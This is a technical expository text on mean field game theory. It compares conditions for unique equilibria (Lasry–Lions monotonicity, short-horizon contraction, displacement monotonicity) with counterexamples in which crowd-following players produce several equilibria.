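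Players may also disagree about which equilibrium is better. When the starting mean is 0.5, a player who begins at x has an expected cost of −3.5x − 7.5 if everyone goes right at full speed and 2.5x − 4.5 if everyone goes left at full speed. Players who start to the left of −0.5 are therefore better off if the crowd goes left, even though the average cost across all players is then higher.

If the population starts at mean 0 and moves right, then at time t its mean is t and the remaining horizon is 3 − t. The game from then on has three equilibria only while t < 1 − t. After t = ½, the population can no longer turn back, because continuing to the right is the only equilibrium.

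The Lasry–Lions proof fails here because of the terminal cost. The running crowd term, the effort term and the terminal term Φ(T) must add up to zero. For the equilibria with final means 3 and −3, the running crowd term is zero because only the terminal cost depends on the population. A player who uses the strategy of one equilibrium in the other loses 6 per unit of time, so the effort term is 12 per unit of time, or 36 over the game. The terminal term is Φ(T) = −(3 − (−3))² = −36, so the gain from matching the crowd exactly offsets what each player would lose by using the other equilibrium's strategy.

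If movement is free (c₀ = 0), the critical horizon is zero, and there are three equilibria from starting mean 0 for every T > 0. In one everyone moves right at full speed, in another everyone moves left at full speed, and in the third nobody moves. In that last case the final mean is 0 and the terminal cost is zero everywhere, so every strategy is optimal. There are therefore also other flows with final mean 0, such as everyone going right for half the game and back for the other half.

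Following the crowd can also produce several equilibria when the state space is discrete. *On non-uniqueness in mean field games* (2019) finds them in a game with two states, and a further problem is to determine which one the corresponding finite-player games select.

### How close monotonicity comes to being necessary

Bardi and Fischer use their construction to test the Lasry–Lions condition on the costs

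F(x, m) = αxM(m) + f(m) and G(x, m) = βxM(m) + g(m).

Terms like f and g don't affect anyone's choice. When players move freely at bounded speed, there is at most one smooth solution (with a growth bound on its derivatives) if α > 0 and β ≥ 0. If α ≤ 0 and β < 0, there are at least two from every starting density with mean 0. The uniqueness result also holds for any convex Lipschitz Hamiltonian. With a smooth Hamiltonian of the kind described above, the non-uniqueness result requires a time horizon longer than some threshold.

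These results leave out the cases in which α and β have opposite signs, but one can work them out by hand for velocities between −1 and 1. The value function is linear in x, with slope

p(t) = βM(T) + α ∫ₜᵀ M(s) ds,

where M(s) is the mean at time s. Players go right when p is negative and left when it is positive.

When α = 1 and β = −1, players avoid the crowd during the game but want to finish with it. If T ≤ 2 and everyone goes right from the start, the slope is p(t) = −T + ½(T² − t²), which is negative for 0 < t ≤ T, so going right is optimal. For longer horizons, the population can stay at mean 0 until time T − 2 and then go right. The slope is zero during the wait, so players lose nothing by waiting.

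With the opposite preferences, for example α = −2, β = 3 and T = 3, one equilibrium has everyone moving right until t = 2 and then turning back, so the final mean is 1. The mirror image of each of these equilibria is also an equilibrium. The same calculation for general α and β shows that a game with starting mean 0 has several equilibria at every horizon whenever α or β is negative.

The condition is therefore almost exact for this family of costs. The remaining case is α = 0 and β ≥ 0, where movement is free and players are indifferent between strategies when the final mean is 0. A strictly convex effort cost removes this indifference.

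The match is less close for costs that are not linear in x. The cost x³M(m) discourages players from being on the crowd's side, so the construction above doesn't apply to it, but this cost still violates the Lasry–Lions condition, as calculated earlier. Bardi and Fischer observe that the sign of the slope of f seems to matter for costs of the form f(x)M(m), and the sign of f itself for local costs f(x)m(x).

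### Stationary games

Stationary games can also have several equilibria, even though they have neither a balanced start nor a reward at the end. In these games, players minimise their long-run average cost, and an equilibrium is a distribution that sustains itself. According to Bardi and Fischer, examples with several stationary equilibria go back to Lasry and Lions's *Mean field games* (2007), and later papers give more explicit ones in which players gain by imitating each other.

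A simple case shows how this can happen. Players live on the interval from 0 to 1, which has reflecting ends, pay ½a² for effort, and pay −k·m(x) for their location, so for k > 0 they are attracted to crowds. Write ν for ½σ², the strength of the noise in the equations. The uniform distribution is always an equilibrium, because if every place is equally crowded there is no reason to move. In any stationary equilibrium the density is proportional to exp(−u/ν), and with φ = √m the two equations reduce to one,

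−2ν²φ″ − kφ³ = λφ,

where λ is the long-run average cost. If k > ν²π², this equation also has a solution in which players gather near one end, and its mirror image is a third equilibrium. Noise alone would disperse the cluster, but each player works against the noise because she expects the others to do so.

Stationary games without noise can have several solutions even when players avoid crowds. *The selection problem for some first-order stationary mean-field games* (2019) shows that monotone costs determine the density of players but not always the value function. In one example the density is zero on an interval, and two value functions that differ by more than a constant fit the same density. This can't happen in a game with a finite horizon, because the flow determines the value function.

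### Potential games

The constructions so far rely on guessing what the crowd does. Briani and Cardaliaguet (2016), in *Stable solutions in potential mean field game systems*, use an indirect argument that requires no explicit solution. They consider potential games, in which the running cost is the derivative of some function 𝓕(m) of the whole distribution, and the terminal cost is the derivative of another function 𝓖(m). Such a game has a potential,

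J = total effort + ∫₀ᵀ 𝓕(m(t)) dt + 𝓖(m(T)),

and any population flow that minimises J is an equilibrium. At a minimum, no small group of players can lower J by changing course. The change in J from such a move is the change in those players' own costs, so none of them wants to deviate.

In a potential game, the Lasry–Lions condition holds exactly when 𝓕 and 𝓖 are convex. Without convexity, J can have several minima, and an equilibrium need not be a minimum.

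The game with terminal cost −M·x illustrates this. Its terminal potential is −½M². If everyone starts with mean 0 and moves at constant velocity a, then

J = c₀a²T − ½(aT)² = a²T( c₀ − T/2 ).

For T < 2c₀, the minimum is at a = 0. For T > 2c₀, the minima are at a = 1 and a = −1, and a = 0 is a maximum but still an equilibrium. At T = 2c₀, J is constant, so there are infinitely many equilibria. For c₀ = 1, T = 3 and starting mean 0.5, J is about −3.13 when everyone goes right at full speed and −0.13 when everyone goes left. The leftward equilibrium is then only a local minimum, so minimising J over all flows would miss it.

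Briani and Cardaliaguet apply the principle to a game that is symmetric under a reflection, with noise and a smooth, strongly convex Hamiltonian. The potential 𝓕 is also symmetric, but it is lower at some asymmetric distribution than at any symmetric one. This can happen, for example, when players want to gather at one of two equally good places. The running cost is θ times the derivative of 𝓕, and there is no terminal cost.

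If the population starts from a symmetric distribution, a fixed-point argument restricted to symmetric flows gives a symmetric equilibrium. The population could instead move in one unit of time to a distribution close to the favoured lopsided one and stay there. This requires effort, but when θ and T are large enough, the lower value of 𝓕 over the rest of the game outweighs this effort, so no symmetric flow can minimise J. A minimiser exists and is an equilibrium, so there is also a lopsided equilibrium, and its reflection is a third. Uniqueness can therefore fail in a long game with strong attraction, even with a smooth Hamiltonian and individual noise.

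Briani and Cardaliaguet call an equilibrium stable if the equations linearised around it have only the zero solution, and they prove that no other equilibrium from the same starting distribution lies close to a stable one. If a flow minimises J from time 0, then its continuation from any later time is stable and is the only minimiser from that time on. This holds even when several flows minimise J from time 0, as going right and going left do when the starting mean is 0.

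Stable equilibria also attract fictitious play, a learning process in which players repeat the whole game many times. Each time, they respond optimally to the average of the earlier flows, starting from an initial guess. If the guess is close enough to a stable equilibrium, play converges to that equilibrium. Several equilibria can be stable at once, so the outcome can depend on the initial guess.

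### Crowds that switch sides

The equilibria in the examples above differ mainly in where the crowd goes, but equilibria can also differ in when it changes direction. *On the existence of oscillating solutions in non-monotone Mean-Field Games* (Cirant, 2017) studies the finite-horizon version of the attraction game on the interval, with cost −k·m(x) (levelling off at very high densities), a uniform starting distribution and no terminal cost. Staying uniform is an equilibrium for every horizon, and the paper examines whether other equilibria branch off from it as the horizon grows.

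To find them, consider a slightly uneven population with density 1 + h(t)cos(πx), where h is small. A positive h means that more players are near 0, and a negative h that more are near 1. Let v(t)cos(πx) be the corresponding change in the value function. If one drops products of small terms, the backward and forward equations become

−v′ + νπ²v = −kh and h′ + νπ²h + π²v = 0,

and eliminating v gives

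h″ = −π²( k − ν²π² )h.

The uniform start requires h(0) = 0. The terminal cost is zero, so v(T) = 0, which means that h′(T) + νπ²h(T) = 0.

When k < ν²π², as in all crowd-averse games, any non-zero h keeps moving away from zero. Then h and h′ have the same sign and the condition at T can't hold, so only the uniform solution remains. When k > ν²π², h oscillates as sin(ωt) with ω = π√(k − ν²π²), and the condition holds when tan(ωT) = −ω/(νπ²). For example, ν = 1/π and k = 2 give ω = π, and the condition holds at the horizons T = 0.75, 1.75, 2.75 and so on.

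This calculation gives only candidates, since it leaves out the nonlinear terms. Cirant proves that if k is between ν²π² and 4ν²π², a continuous branch of true equilibria starts at each of these horizons. Near the start of the nth branch, the population is shifted toward one end of the interval and switches ends n − 1 times before the game ends. Since n can be any positive integer, there are equilibria with any number of switches if the horizon is long enough.

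By the theorem, a branch either meets the uniform solution again at another horizon or continues to arbitrarily long games. In the numerical experiments, all branches continued. Far along the first branch, the population gathers quickly at one end and stays there until shortly before the game finishes. On the second branch, it gathers at one end, waits until about T/2 and then crosses quickly to the other. The number of switches did not change along any branch, though Cirant has no proof that this always holds. If it does, the number of equilibria keeps growing with the horizon.

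When k lies between 0 and ν²π², players prefer crowded places and the Lasry–Lions condition fails, but no other equilibria branch off from the uniform distribution. Violating the condition therefore isn't enough to create other equilibria near the uniform one, because noise can disperse a crowd faster than weak attraction gathers it.

The branches of equilibria also depend on the shape of the Hamiltonian. In the same game with H(p) = ½|p|^1.9, which has no second derivative at zero, the computed branches no longer ended at the uniform solution and seemed to continue down to very short horizons. With exponent 2.1, the first branch turned back toward longer horizons before it reached the uniform solution. These results are numerical, but they agree with those for the game with free movement, where a corner in the Hamiltonian allows several equilibria at every horizon.

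### Two populations

Many applications have more than one kind of player, such as two groups of residents in a city. Let M₁ and M₂ be the means of the two populations, and let a player at x pay x(α₁M₁ + β₁M₂) if she belongs to population 1 and x(α₂M₁ + β₂M₂) if she belongs to population 2. Bardi and Fischer extend the uniqueness proof by multiplying the equations of population 1 by a positive weight λ before adding everything up. If D₁ and D₂ are the differences in the means between two equilibria, the running crowd term is then

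λα₁D₁² + (λβ₁ + α₂)D₁D₂ + β₂D₂².

For uniqueness, this expression must be positive unless both differences are zero, and the corresponding expression for the terminal costs, with the same λ, must not be negative.

If terminal costs involve no interaction between the populations and no attraction within them, a suitable λ exists whenever α₁ and β₂ are positive and α₁β₂ > β₁α₂. These inequalities mean that each population is averse to its own crowd and that this aversion outweighs the effect of the populations on each other. When one population chases and the other flees, β₁ and α₂ have opposite signs, so aversion within each population is enough.

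Bardi and Fischer give two kinds of counterexamples, both with free movement and starting means of 0. If all players are attracted to both populations, everyone can go right or everyone can go left. If players are attracted to their own population and avoid the other, the two populations separate, and either one can take the right-hand side. In both cases players are attracted to their own population or indifferent to it, so these examples are far from the cases covered by the uniqueness theorem.

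With two populations, aversion to one's own crowd does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose players choose velocities between −1 and 1, and the only costs are terminal: x(M₁ + 2M₂) for population 1 and x(2M₁ + M₂) for population 2, where M₁ and M₂ are the populations' mean final positions. Every player dislikes both crowds, but dislikes the other population's more. If population 1 moves right at full speed and population 2 moves left, the final means are T and −T, where T is the horizon. The terminal costs are then −Tx for population 1 and Tx for population 2, so each population's direction minimises its cost. Swapping the directions gives a second equilibrium, and both exist for every horizon.

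Cirant finds the same kind of instability in a model based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. Players are penalized where their own group's share of the local population is below a threshold, and the penalty grows with the shortfall. Suppose both groups start uniformly spread over the interval, so each makes up half the population everywhere.

If both thresholds are below one half, everyone is satisfied and no branch starts from the mixed state. If both are above one half, the linearised equations split into two parts, one of which matches the linearised equations for the single population with attraction. The strength of attraction is k = (K₁ + K₂)/4, where K₁ and K₂ are the rates at which the two groups' costs grow with the shortfall. For K₁ = 5, K₂ = 3 and ν = 1/π, k = 2 and the branches start at the same horizons as before, T = 0.75, 1.75 and so on. In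 these equilibria, the two groups occupy opposite ends of the interval, and on all branches except the first they trade places during the game.

If only one group's threshold is above one half, only that group begins to shift, while the more tolerant group stays evenly spread. In the numerical experiment, the tolerant group began to move only further along the branch, after the other group's clustering had left tolerant players in some places below their own threshold.

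## Short horizons and weak interaction

Several of the crowd-following games above have only one equilibrium when the horizon is short, because players have too little time to turn a change in expectations into an equally large change in behaviour. The Lasry–Lions condition can't explain this uniqueness, since these games' costs violate it at every horizon.

To make this precise, suppose every expected flow m has exactly one best response R(m), and let d be a distance between flows. The map R is a contraction if there is a number k < 1 such that

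d( R(m), R(m′) ) ≤ k · d(m, m′)

for all m and m′. If m and m′ are both equilibria, then R(m) = m and R(m′) = m′, so d(m, m′) ≤ k · d(m, m′). This is possible only if the distance is zero.

If the space of flows is complete, meaning it has no gaps, a contraction also has a fixed point, and repeatedly replacing the expected flow with the response to it converges to that fixed point. For k = ½, ten rounds reduce the error by a factor of about a thousand.

 

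For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Linear quadratic mean field games* (2019) shows that the contraction condition also keeps the equations of the corresponding finite-player games solvable as the number of players grows. The existence of a mean field equilibrium alone does not ensure this.

In the game with effort cost c₀a² and terminal cost −M·x, if players expect the final mean to be one unit higher, the actual final mean rises by T/(2c₀), as long as players are below full speed. The contraction bound T < 2c₀, which keeps this factor below 1, is exact because the equilibrium is unique for every starting distribution if and only if the bound holds.

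If the terminal cost is +M·x instead, players avoid the crowd and the response has slope −T/(2c₀). It stops being a contraction at the same horizon, but the equilibrium is unique for every T because a decreasing response crosses the diagonal only once. Contraction is therefore sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness.

### One backward and one forward estimate

In most games the response has no explicit formula, so one has to bound it. The bound depends on how much a change in the flow changes the value function and how much a change in the value function changes the flow.

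Bardi and Fischer carry this out in any dimension. The calculation is simplest on the line with ½σ² = 1. Take two equilibria with the same initial distribution, and let m = m₁ − m₂ be the difference of their densities and w = ∂ₓu₁ − ∂ₓu₂ the difference of the slopes of their value functions. Write ‖f‖² for ∫ f² dx, and suppose that

‖F(·, m₁) − F(·, m₂)‖² ≤ L_F ‖m₁ − m₂‖²,

with the same inequality, and a constant L_G, for the slope of G. Let b be the players' highest speed, and let a be the highest density times the largest value of |H″|.

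Subtract the two backward equations, differentiate in x, multiply by w and integrate. The noise contributes −‖∂ₓw‖², which is large enough to absorb every other term containing ∂ₓw. What remains is

−d/dt ‖w‖² ≤ b²‖w‖² + L_F‖m‖².

Grönwall's inequality turns such a bound on a growth rate into a bound on the quantity itself, at the price of an exponential factor. Working back from time T, it gives

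‖w(t)‖² ≤ e^(b²T) ( L_G‖m(T)‖² + L_F ∫ₜᵀ ‖m(s)‖² ds ).

The forward equations lead in the same way to d/dt ‖m‖² ≤ b²‖m‖² + a²‖w‖². Since m is zero at the start,

‖m(t)‖² ≤ a² e^(b²T) ∫₀ᵗ ‖w(s)‖² ds.

Now let S be the largest value of ‖w(t)‖² during the game. By the forward estimate, ‖m(t)‖² is at most a²e^(b²T)tS. Putting this into the backward estimate gives

S ≤ S · a² e^(2b²T) ( L_G T + ½L_F T² ).

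If the factor multiplying S is below 1, then S = 0. The two value functions then have the same slope everywhere, so players move the same way in both equilibria and the flows coincide.

The powers of T reflect the time available for differences to build up. The exponential appears because players who start to diverge face different conditions later, and so diverge further. In the game with terminal cost −M·x, the best velocity is the same at every position, so this feedback is absent and the slope grows only linearly with T.

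Similar constants appear in other settings. In *Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (2025), which allows different kinds of players, the contraction factor is L√(CT), where L measures the sensitivity of the model and C is another constant. Doubling L therefore divides the permitted horizon by four. *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) obtains the factor √( C₂(T) e^(T·C₃(T)) ), which tends to zero as T does.

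### The short-horizon theorem

The theorem of Bardi and Fischer makes four main assumptions. First, the Hamiltonian H has continuous second derivatives, or at least a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in its argument. Second, the costs satisfy the two inequalities with L_F and L_G. Third, the initial density is bounded. Fourth, either the first and second derivatives of H are bounded, or the value functions have bounded gradients. Under these assumptions, there is a T̄ > 0 such that any two smooth solutions coincide if the horizon is shorter than T̄ and the difference of their gradients is square-integrable.

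The theorem requires neither monotone costs nor a convex Hamiltonian. For example, it allows a local cost F(x, m(x)) that changes at most in proportion to changes in the density, whether it rises or falls with crowding. It also allows costs that depend on a smoothed version of the population.

Pierre-Louis Lions presented a result of this kind in a 2009 lecture, for periodic boundary conditions and a terminal cost that does not depend on the population. Bardi and Fischer replace his harder estimates with the simpler ones above and let the terminal cost depend on the final distribution. If the terminal cost does not depend on the distribution, then L_G = 0 and the condition on the line is a√L_F · T e^(b²T) < √2. An argument of Lions improves √2 to π/2.

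For any fixed T, the factor multiplying S in the same inequality is also below 1 if L_F and L_G are small enough, which means that the population has little influence on costs. The same is true if the second derivatives of H are small enough, so that players hardly change their velocity when the value function changes. For the effort cost c₀a², the second derivative of H is at most 1/(2c₀), which is small when c₀ is large.

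The theorem is useful where crowd aversion is an implausible assumption. For example, *Mean Field Games of Controls with Boundary Conditions & Invariance Constraints* (2025) studies games in which players also respond to the distribution of the others' actions. It proves uniqueness under Lasry–Lions monotonicity and, separately, for short horizons without monotonicity. It notes that the short-horizon assumption may be more realistic for some models.

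However, the permitted horizon can be very short. Suppose a = b = 1, the terminal cost does not depend on the population, and the running cost is m(x), so that L_F = 1. The inequality with √2 then holds only for T below about 0.70, and the improvement by Lions raises this limit to about 0.75. The limit with √2 rises to 1.97 if the running cost is m(x)/10, and to 5.54 if it is m(x)/1000. Because of the exponential, making the interaction a thousand times weaker lengthens the permitted horizon only about eightfold.

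For the cost m(x), the equilibrium is unique at every horizon because this cost satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition. The cost −m(x) attracts players to crowds, but it has the same constant L_F and therefore the same limit. The estimates square every difference, which removes the sign that distinguishes aversion to crowds from attraction to them. Beyond the limit, the estimates do not determine whether other equilibria exist.

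Weak noise also shortens the permitted horizon. With ½σ² = ν, the exponent 2b²T becomes 2b²T/ν, so the horizon shrinks to zero as the noise disappears. This is a weakness of the method, because in the game with terminal cost −M·x the exact limit is 2c₀ at every noise level.

### Why a kink defeats the theorem

The forward estimate requires the velocity H′(∂ₓu) to change by at most a constant a times the change in the slope ∂ₓu of the value function. No such constant exists when players move freely at speeds up to 1, because the Hamiltonian is then |p| and the best velocity jumps between 1 and −1 as the slope passes through zero.

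With terminal cost −M·x and starting mean M₀, the resulting mean is M₀ + T when players expect a positive mean and M₀ − T when they expect a negative one. An arbitrarily small change in expectations can therefore move the outcome by 2T. Shortening the game shrinks this jump but does not remove the discontinuity, so for M₀ = 0 there are several equilibria at every horizon.

Bardi and Fischer only guess that a continuous gradient of H is indispensable, because their counterexamples violate other assumptions of the theorem too. For instance, the slope of −M·x is constant on the whole line, so when M changes, the change in slope is not square-integrable. The game with effort cost c₀a² supports their guess. Adding the effort cost removes the kink in H and changes nothing else, so the terminal cost is the same and the same integrability conditions fail, but the equilibrium is unique for T < 2c₀.

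A continuous gradient may not be enough to guarantee uniqueness over short horizons, though. In Cirant's numerical experiments with H(p) = ½|p|^1.9, the additional equilibria seemed to persist down to very short horizons. The derivative of this Hamiltonian is continuous but not Lipschitz near p = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Games with finitely many actions have the same difficulty, because the best action switches abruptly when two actions tie. In *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026) smooth the response by adding to the cost a term that rewards randomising between actions. Each expected flow then has a single best response, which varies smoothly with the flow, but the equilibrium is that of a slightly different game.

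Yan and colleagues also discount future costs. Without discounting, expected changes in the distant future can add up and strongly affect what players do now. A sufficiently high discount rate limits this effect, and the resulting contraction condition does not depend on the horizon. However, the condition requires players to be impatient, which may not suit the situation being modelled.

### Joining short games together

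It is difficult to prove uniqueness over a long horizon by dividing the game into short stretches and proving uniqueness on each, starting with the last. The value function at the start of one stretch serves as the terminal cost of the stretch before it, and this new terminal cost may depend more strongly on the population than the original one.

In the game with terminal cost −M·x, dividing the horizon into shorter stretches does not extend the contraction argument beyond a total length of 2c₀. Suppose the last stretch has length τ < 2c₀ and begins with mean m, close enough to zero that nobody moves at full speed. The final mean then satisfies M = m + τM/(2c₀), so M = m/(1 − τ/(2c₀)). Apart from terms that do not depend on x, the terminal cost of the preceding stretch is therefore −βm·x with β = 1/(1 − τ/(2c₀)). For this cost the contraction argument allows a length of 2c₀/β = 2c₀ − τ, which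 brings the total to 2c₀.

When players avoid the crowd, the same calculation gives β = 1/(1 + τ/(2c₀)). The dependence on the population weakens further back in time, so the next stretch can be up to 2c₀ + τ long, and repeating the step reaches any horizon.

Some proofs combine contraction and monotonicity. Bardi and Fischer describe a proof for games with common noise that first constructs the unique solution on a short interval by contraction, then uses a weak form of monotonicity to extend it to any horizon. *Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls* (2026) also extends an earlier short-horizon result to arbitrary horizons, by adding a monotonicity condition that continues to hold as one moves backward in time.

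### Weak interaction at any horizon

In some games the strength of the interaction alone decides whether the response is a contraction. Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan (2026), in *Mean field games with terminal state constraints*, study investors who must finish with at least a fixed amount of wealth c. Each investor maximises the expected value of

X − (γ/2)(X − θm)²,

where X is her final wealth, m is the average final wealth, γ > 0 measures risk aversion, and θ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much she compares herself with the others.

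Written as a cost, this objective contains the term −γθXm. For two distributions with means m₁ and m₂, the Lasry–Lions integral is −γθ(m₁ − m₂)², which is negative whenever θ > 0 and the means differ. The uniqueness theorem that Campi and colleagues prove assumes Lasry–Lions monotonicity, so it does not apply to their investment game.

They use a contraction instead. When each investor trades her own asset and there is no common noise, her best final wealth is

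X = max( c, 1/γ + θm − (h/γ)Y ).

Y is a random factor that reflects how costly it is to secure wealth in each state of the market, and the number h is chosen to make the plan affordable. For a fixed h, one extra unit of m raises X by θ, or by less if the floor c binds. The average of X therefore rises by at most θ < 1, so each h is compatible with only one m. Campi and colleagues then show that only one h satisfies the budget.

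This argument holds for any horizon T. Without the floor, and with h adjusting to the budget, one extra unit of m raises the average by θ(1 − e^(−ρ²T)), where ρ is the asset's expected return divided by its volatility (the interest rate is zero). The response increases with T but always stays below θ.

Weak interaction can also be used to prove existence. In *Kernel-Based Heterogeneous Mean Field Games on a Continuum Type Space*, Wang and Xia (2026) consider a continuum of player types. A kernel K specifies how strongly the average state of each type affects every other type, and κ is the largest factor by which K can amplify a profile of averages.

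If the squared size of the expected profile is at most R, the squared size of the resulting profile is at most κ²( C₁ + C₂(1 + T)R ), where C₁ and C₂ are constants of the model. When C₂(1 + T)κ² < 1, this bound is at most R for large enough R. The response map then sends a ball into itself, and Schauder's theorem gives an equilibrium. Uniqueness remains open because the condition bounds the responses but does not ensure that the responses to two different profiles are closer together than the profiles are.

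A stronger bound on κ would make the map a contraction, but Wang and Xia prove uniqueness by monotonicity because it also covers stronger interactions. In their example with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, the condition is

q > sκ + c²κ²/(4r),

where q is the smallest strength of a player's own penalty on her state, s and c measure how strongly the population affects rewards and dynamics, and r measures how effectively players can steer. If q, s, c and r all equal 1, the condition holds for κ below about 0.83. It does not involve T, so in this example a long horizon can restrict the existence proof but not the uniqueness proof.

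## Displacement monotonicity

The Lasry–Lions condition excludes attraction to the crowd, and contraction arguments allow it only when the game is short or the interaction is weak. But the equilibrium can still be unique under attraction if each player also has a strong incentive, independent of the crowd, to stay near some fixed place. Displacement monotonicity is a condition on the relative strength of these two motives.

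### Moving players instead of comparing places

Let X₁ and X₂ be random positions with finite mean square and with distributions m₁ and m₂. One can think of them as the positions of the same randomly chosen player before and after the population rearranges itself. A terminal cost G is displacement monotone if, for every such pair,

E [ ( ∂ₓG(X₁, m₁) − ∂ₓG(X₂, m₂) ) · (X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ 0.

Here ∂ₓG is the marginal cost of position, the rate at which a player's cost changes when she alone moves. The condition requires marginal costs to rise, on average, in the direction the players have moved.

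In the same notation, the Lasry–Lions condition is

E [ G(X₁, m₁) + G(X₂, m₂) − G(X₁, m₂) − G(X₂, m₁) ] ≥ 0.

Each of these four terms contains only one of the two positions, so the sum depends only on how many players are at each place. The displacement condition multiplies marginal costs by X₁ − X₂, so it also depends on which player goes where.

Suppose two equally large groups, one close to x and the other close to y, trade places while everyone else stays put. The distribution m does not change, so the Lasry–Lions expression is zero. The displacement condition, however, requires (∂ₓG(x, m) − ∂ₓG(y, m))·(x − y) ≥ 0. Since this must hold for all x and y, G is convex in x. Alpár Mészáros and Chenchen Mou use this swap in *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* to prove that every displacement monotone cost with Lipschitz marginal costs is convex in the player's own position.

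Convexity is a strong requirement. A bounded function on the whole line is convex only if it is constant, so the terminal cost φ(x)∫φ dm of the left-or-right game is not displacement monotone, and a bounded congestion cost that varies with position is not either.

For smooth costs one can also state the condition for small displacements. On the line it becomes

E [ ∂ₓₓG(X, m) η² ] + E [ ∂ₓ∂_μG(X, m, X̃) η η̃ ] ≥ 0,

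where η is the displacement of a player at X, and (X̃, η̃) is an independent copy of (X, η) that represents another player. The derivative ∂ₓ∂_μG(x, m, y) measures how the marginal cost at x changes when players at y move. Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity*, set this condition beside that of Lasry and Lions, which for smooth costs requires the second term alone to be non-negative. A convex cost that satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition is therefore also displacement monotone. But displacement monotonicity allows the second term to be negative as long as the first outweighs it.

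The cost G(x, m) = kx²/2 + βxM(m), where M(m) is the population's mean, shows the difference. Its marginal cost is kx + βM(m). Writing D for X₁ − X₂, the displacement condition is

k E[D²] + β ( E[D] )² ≥ 0.

Since (E[D])² is at most E[D²], this holds for every D exactly when k ≥ 0 and k + β ≥ 0. The Lasry–Lions condition, by contrast, depends only on the sign of β.

For k = 1 and β = −½, the cost is therefore displacement monotone but not Lasry–Lions monotone. Lasry–Lions monotonicity does not imply displacement monotonicity either. The cost cos x does not depend on the population, so it trivially satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition, but it is not convex and hence not displacement monotone.

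### Two kinds of convexity

In a potential game, the Lasry–Lions condition and displacement monotonicity both mean that the potential behind each cost is convex, but along different paths between distributions.

For Lasry–Lions monotonicity, the path from m₁ to m₂ consists of the mixtures (1 − s)m₁ + s·m₂, for s from 0 to 1. For displacement monotonicity, it consists of the distributions of (1 − s)X₁ + sX₂, where X₁ and X₂ have distributions m₁ and m₂, so each player moves in a straight line. If everyone is at 0 in m₁ and at 1 in m₂, the halfway mixture has half the players at 0 and half at 1, while the halfway displacement has everyone at ½. Cecchin and Delarue (2022), in *Weak Solutions to the Master Equation of Potential Mean Field Games*, describe Lasry–Lions monotonicity as perturbing measures and displacement monotonicity as perturbing random variables.

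Suppose the potential is half the variance of the population. The corresponding cost is x²/2 − xM(m), which players can lower by moving toward the average position. Along the mixtures in the example, the potential rises from 0 to 1/8 and falls back to 0, so it is not convex. It stays at 0 along the displacements in the example, and for any other displacement, the variance of X₁ + s(X₂ − X₁) is a quadratic function of s whose leading coefficient is the variance of X₂ − X₁, so the potential is convex.

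By contrast, the potential ∫φ dm is linear along mixtures, but when everyone moves from x to y, it takes the values of φ along the segment between them, so it is displacement convex only if φ is convex.

### The proof

The proof follows individual players and their marginal costs. Let ℓ(x, a, m) be the running cost of a player at x who moves at velocity a. This form includes L(a) + F(x, m), and also costs of effort that depend on the crowd. Displacement monotonicity of ℓ means that

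E [ (∂ₓℓ₁ − ∂ₓℓ₂)·(X₁ − X₂) + (∂ₐℓ₁ − ∂ₐℓ₂)·(a₁ − a₂) ] ≥ 0

for all random positions and velocities, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are evaluated at (X₁, a₁, m₁) and (X₂, a₂, m₂).

For a player on her optimal path X(t), define the adjoint P(t) = ∇u(t, X(t)). This is the rate at which her remaining cost would rise if someone shifted her position slightly. The optimality equations are

dX = a dt + σ dW,

dP = −∂ₓℓ(X, a, m) dt + (noise with mean zero), with P(T) = ∂ₓG(X(T), m(T)),

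P = −∂ₐℓ(X, a, m).

Differentiating the backward equation in x gives the equation for dP. P is the expected total of future marginal costs, so it decreases by the current marginal cost as time passes. The last equation means that, at the best velocity, a small increase in speed raises the current cost by as much as it lowers future costs.

Now take two equilibria with the same initial distribution. Let each player start at the same point in both and receive the same shocks, and define

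Ψ(t) = E [ (P₁ − P₂)·(X₁ − X₂) ].

The shocks cancel in X₁ − X₂, which therefore changes at the rate a₁ − a₂. By the product rule,

Ψ′(t) = −E [ (∂ₓℓ₁ − ∂ₓℓ₂)·(X₁ − X₂) ] + E [ (P₁ − P₂)·(a₁ − a₂) ].

Substituting P = −∂ₐℓ makes the right-hand side the negative of the expression in the condition on ℓ, so Ψ never increases. Ψ starts at 0 because X₁ = X₂ initially, and its final value is at least 0 by the condition on G. Therefore Ψ is zero throughout the game.

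If ℓ = L(a) + F(x, m) and the second derivative of L is at least c > 0, then −Ψ′ is at least c·E|a₁ − a₂|². The velocities therefore agree at almost every time, so each player follows the same path in both equilibria, and the two flows coincide. The Lasry–Lions proof has the same structure, but it uses Φ, which pairs differences of values with differences of densities, whereas Ψ pairs differences of marginal values with differences of positions.

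Mészáros and Mou also treat non-separable running costs, using strong convexity of the Hamiltonian and Grönwall's inequality. They measure the distance between two distributions by the smallest root-mean-square distance players would have to travel to turn one into the other. The distance between two equilibrium flows is at most a constant times the distance between their starting distributions. With a separable Hamiltonian and effort cost ½|a|², this constant is 1, because the velocity is −P, so E|X₁ − X₂|² changes at the rate −2Ψ, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(T) ≥ 0 even if the populations start differently.

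The calculation also works in discrete time. *Numerical analysis of first-order mean field games under displacement monotonicity* (2026) uses it to compare numerical solutions of games without noise.

### Uniqueness without noise

This proof does not use the strength of the noise, but it does need the value function to have a gradient along the players' paths. Convexity rules out kinks in the value function, such as the one where the whole population starts in the left-or-right game.

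The value function is convex in the starting position because the costs are convex in position and velocity together. A player who starts halfway between two points x and y can follow the average of the optimal paths from x and y, using the average of their velocities. By convexity, her cost is then at most the average of the two optimal costs. A convex function can have kinks that point down, like the one in |x|, but none that point up, like the one in −|x|. A minimum of smooth alternatives can have only kinks that point up, so a value function that is both convex and such a minimum has no kinks.

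Mészáros and Mou bound the value function's second derivative independently of the noise. The optimal velocity is then Lipschitz in position, so only one path leaves each starting point. This gives existence and uniqueness for every initial distribution with finite mean square. The distribution may even place all players at a single point, a case that the bounded-density theorem for Lasry–Lions monotone games excludes.

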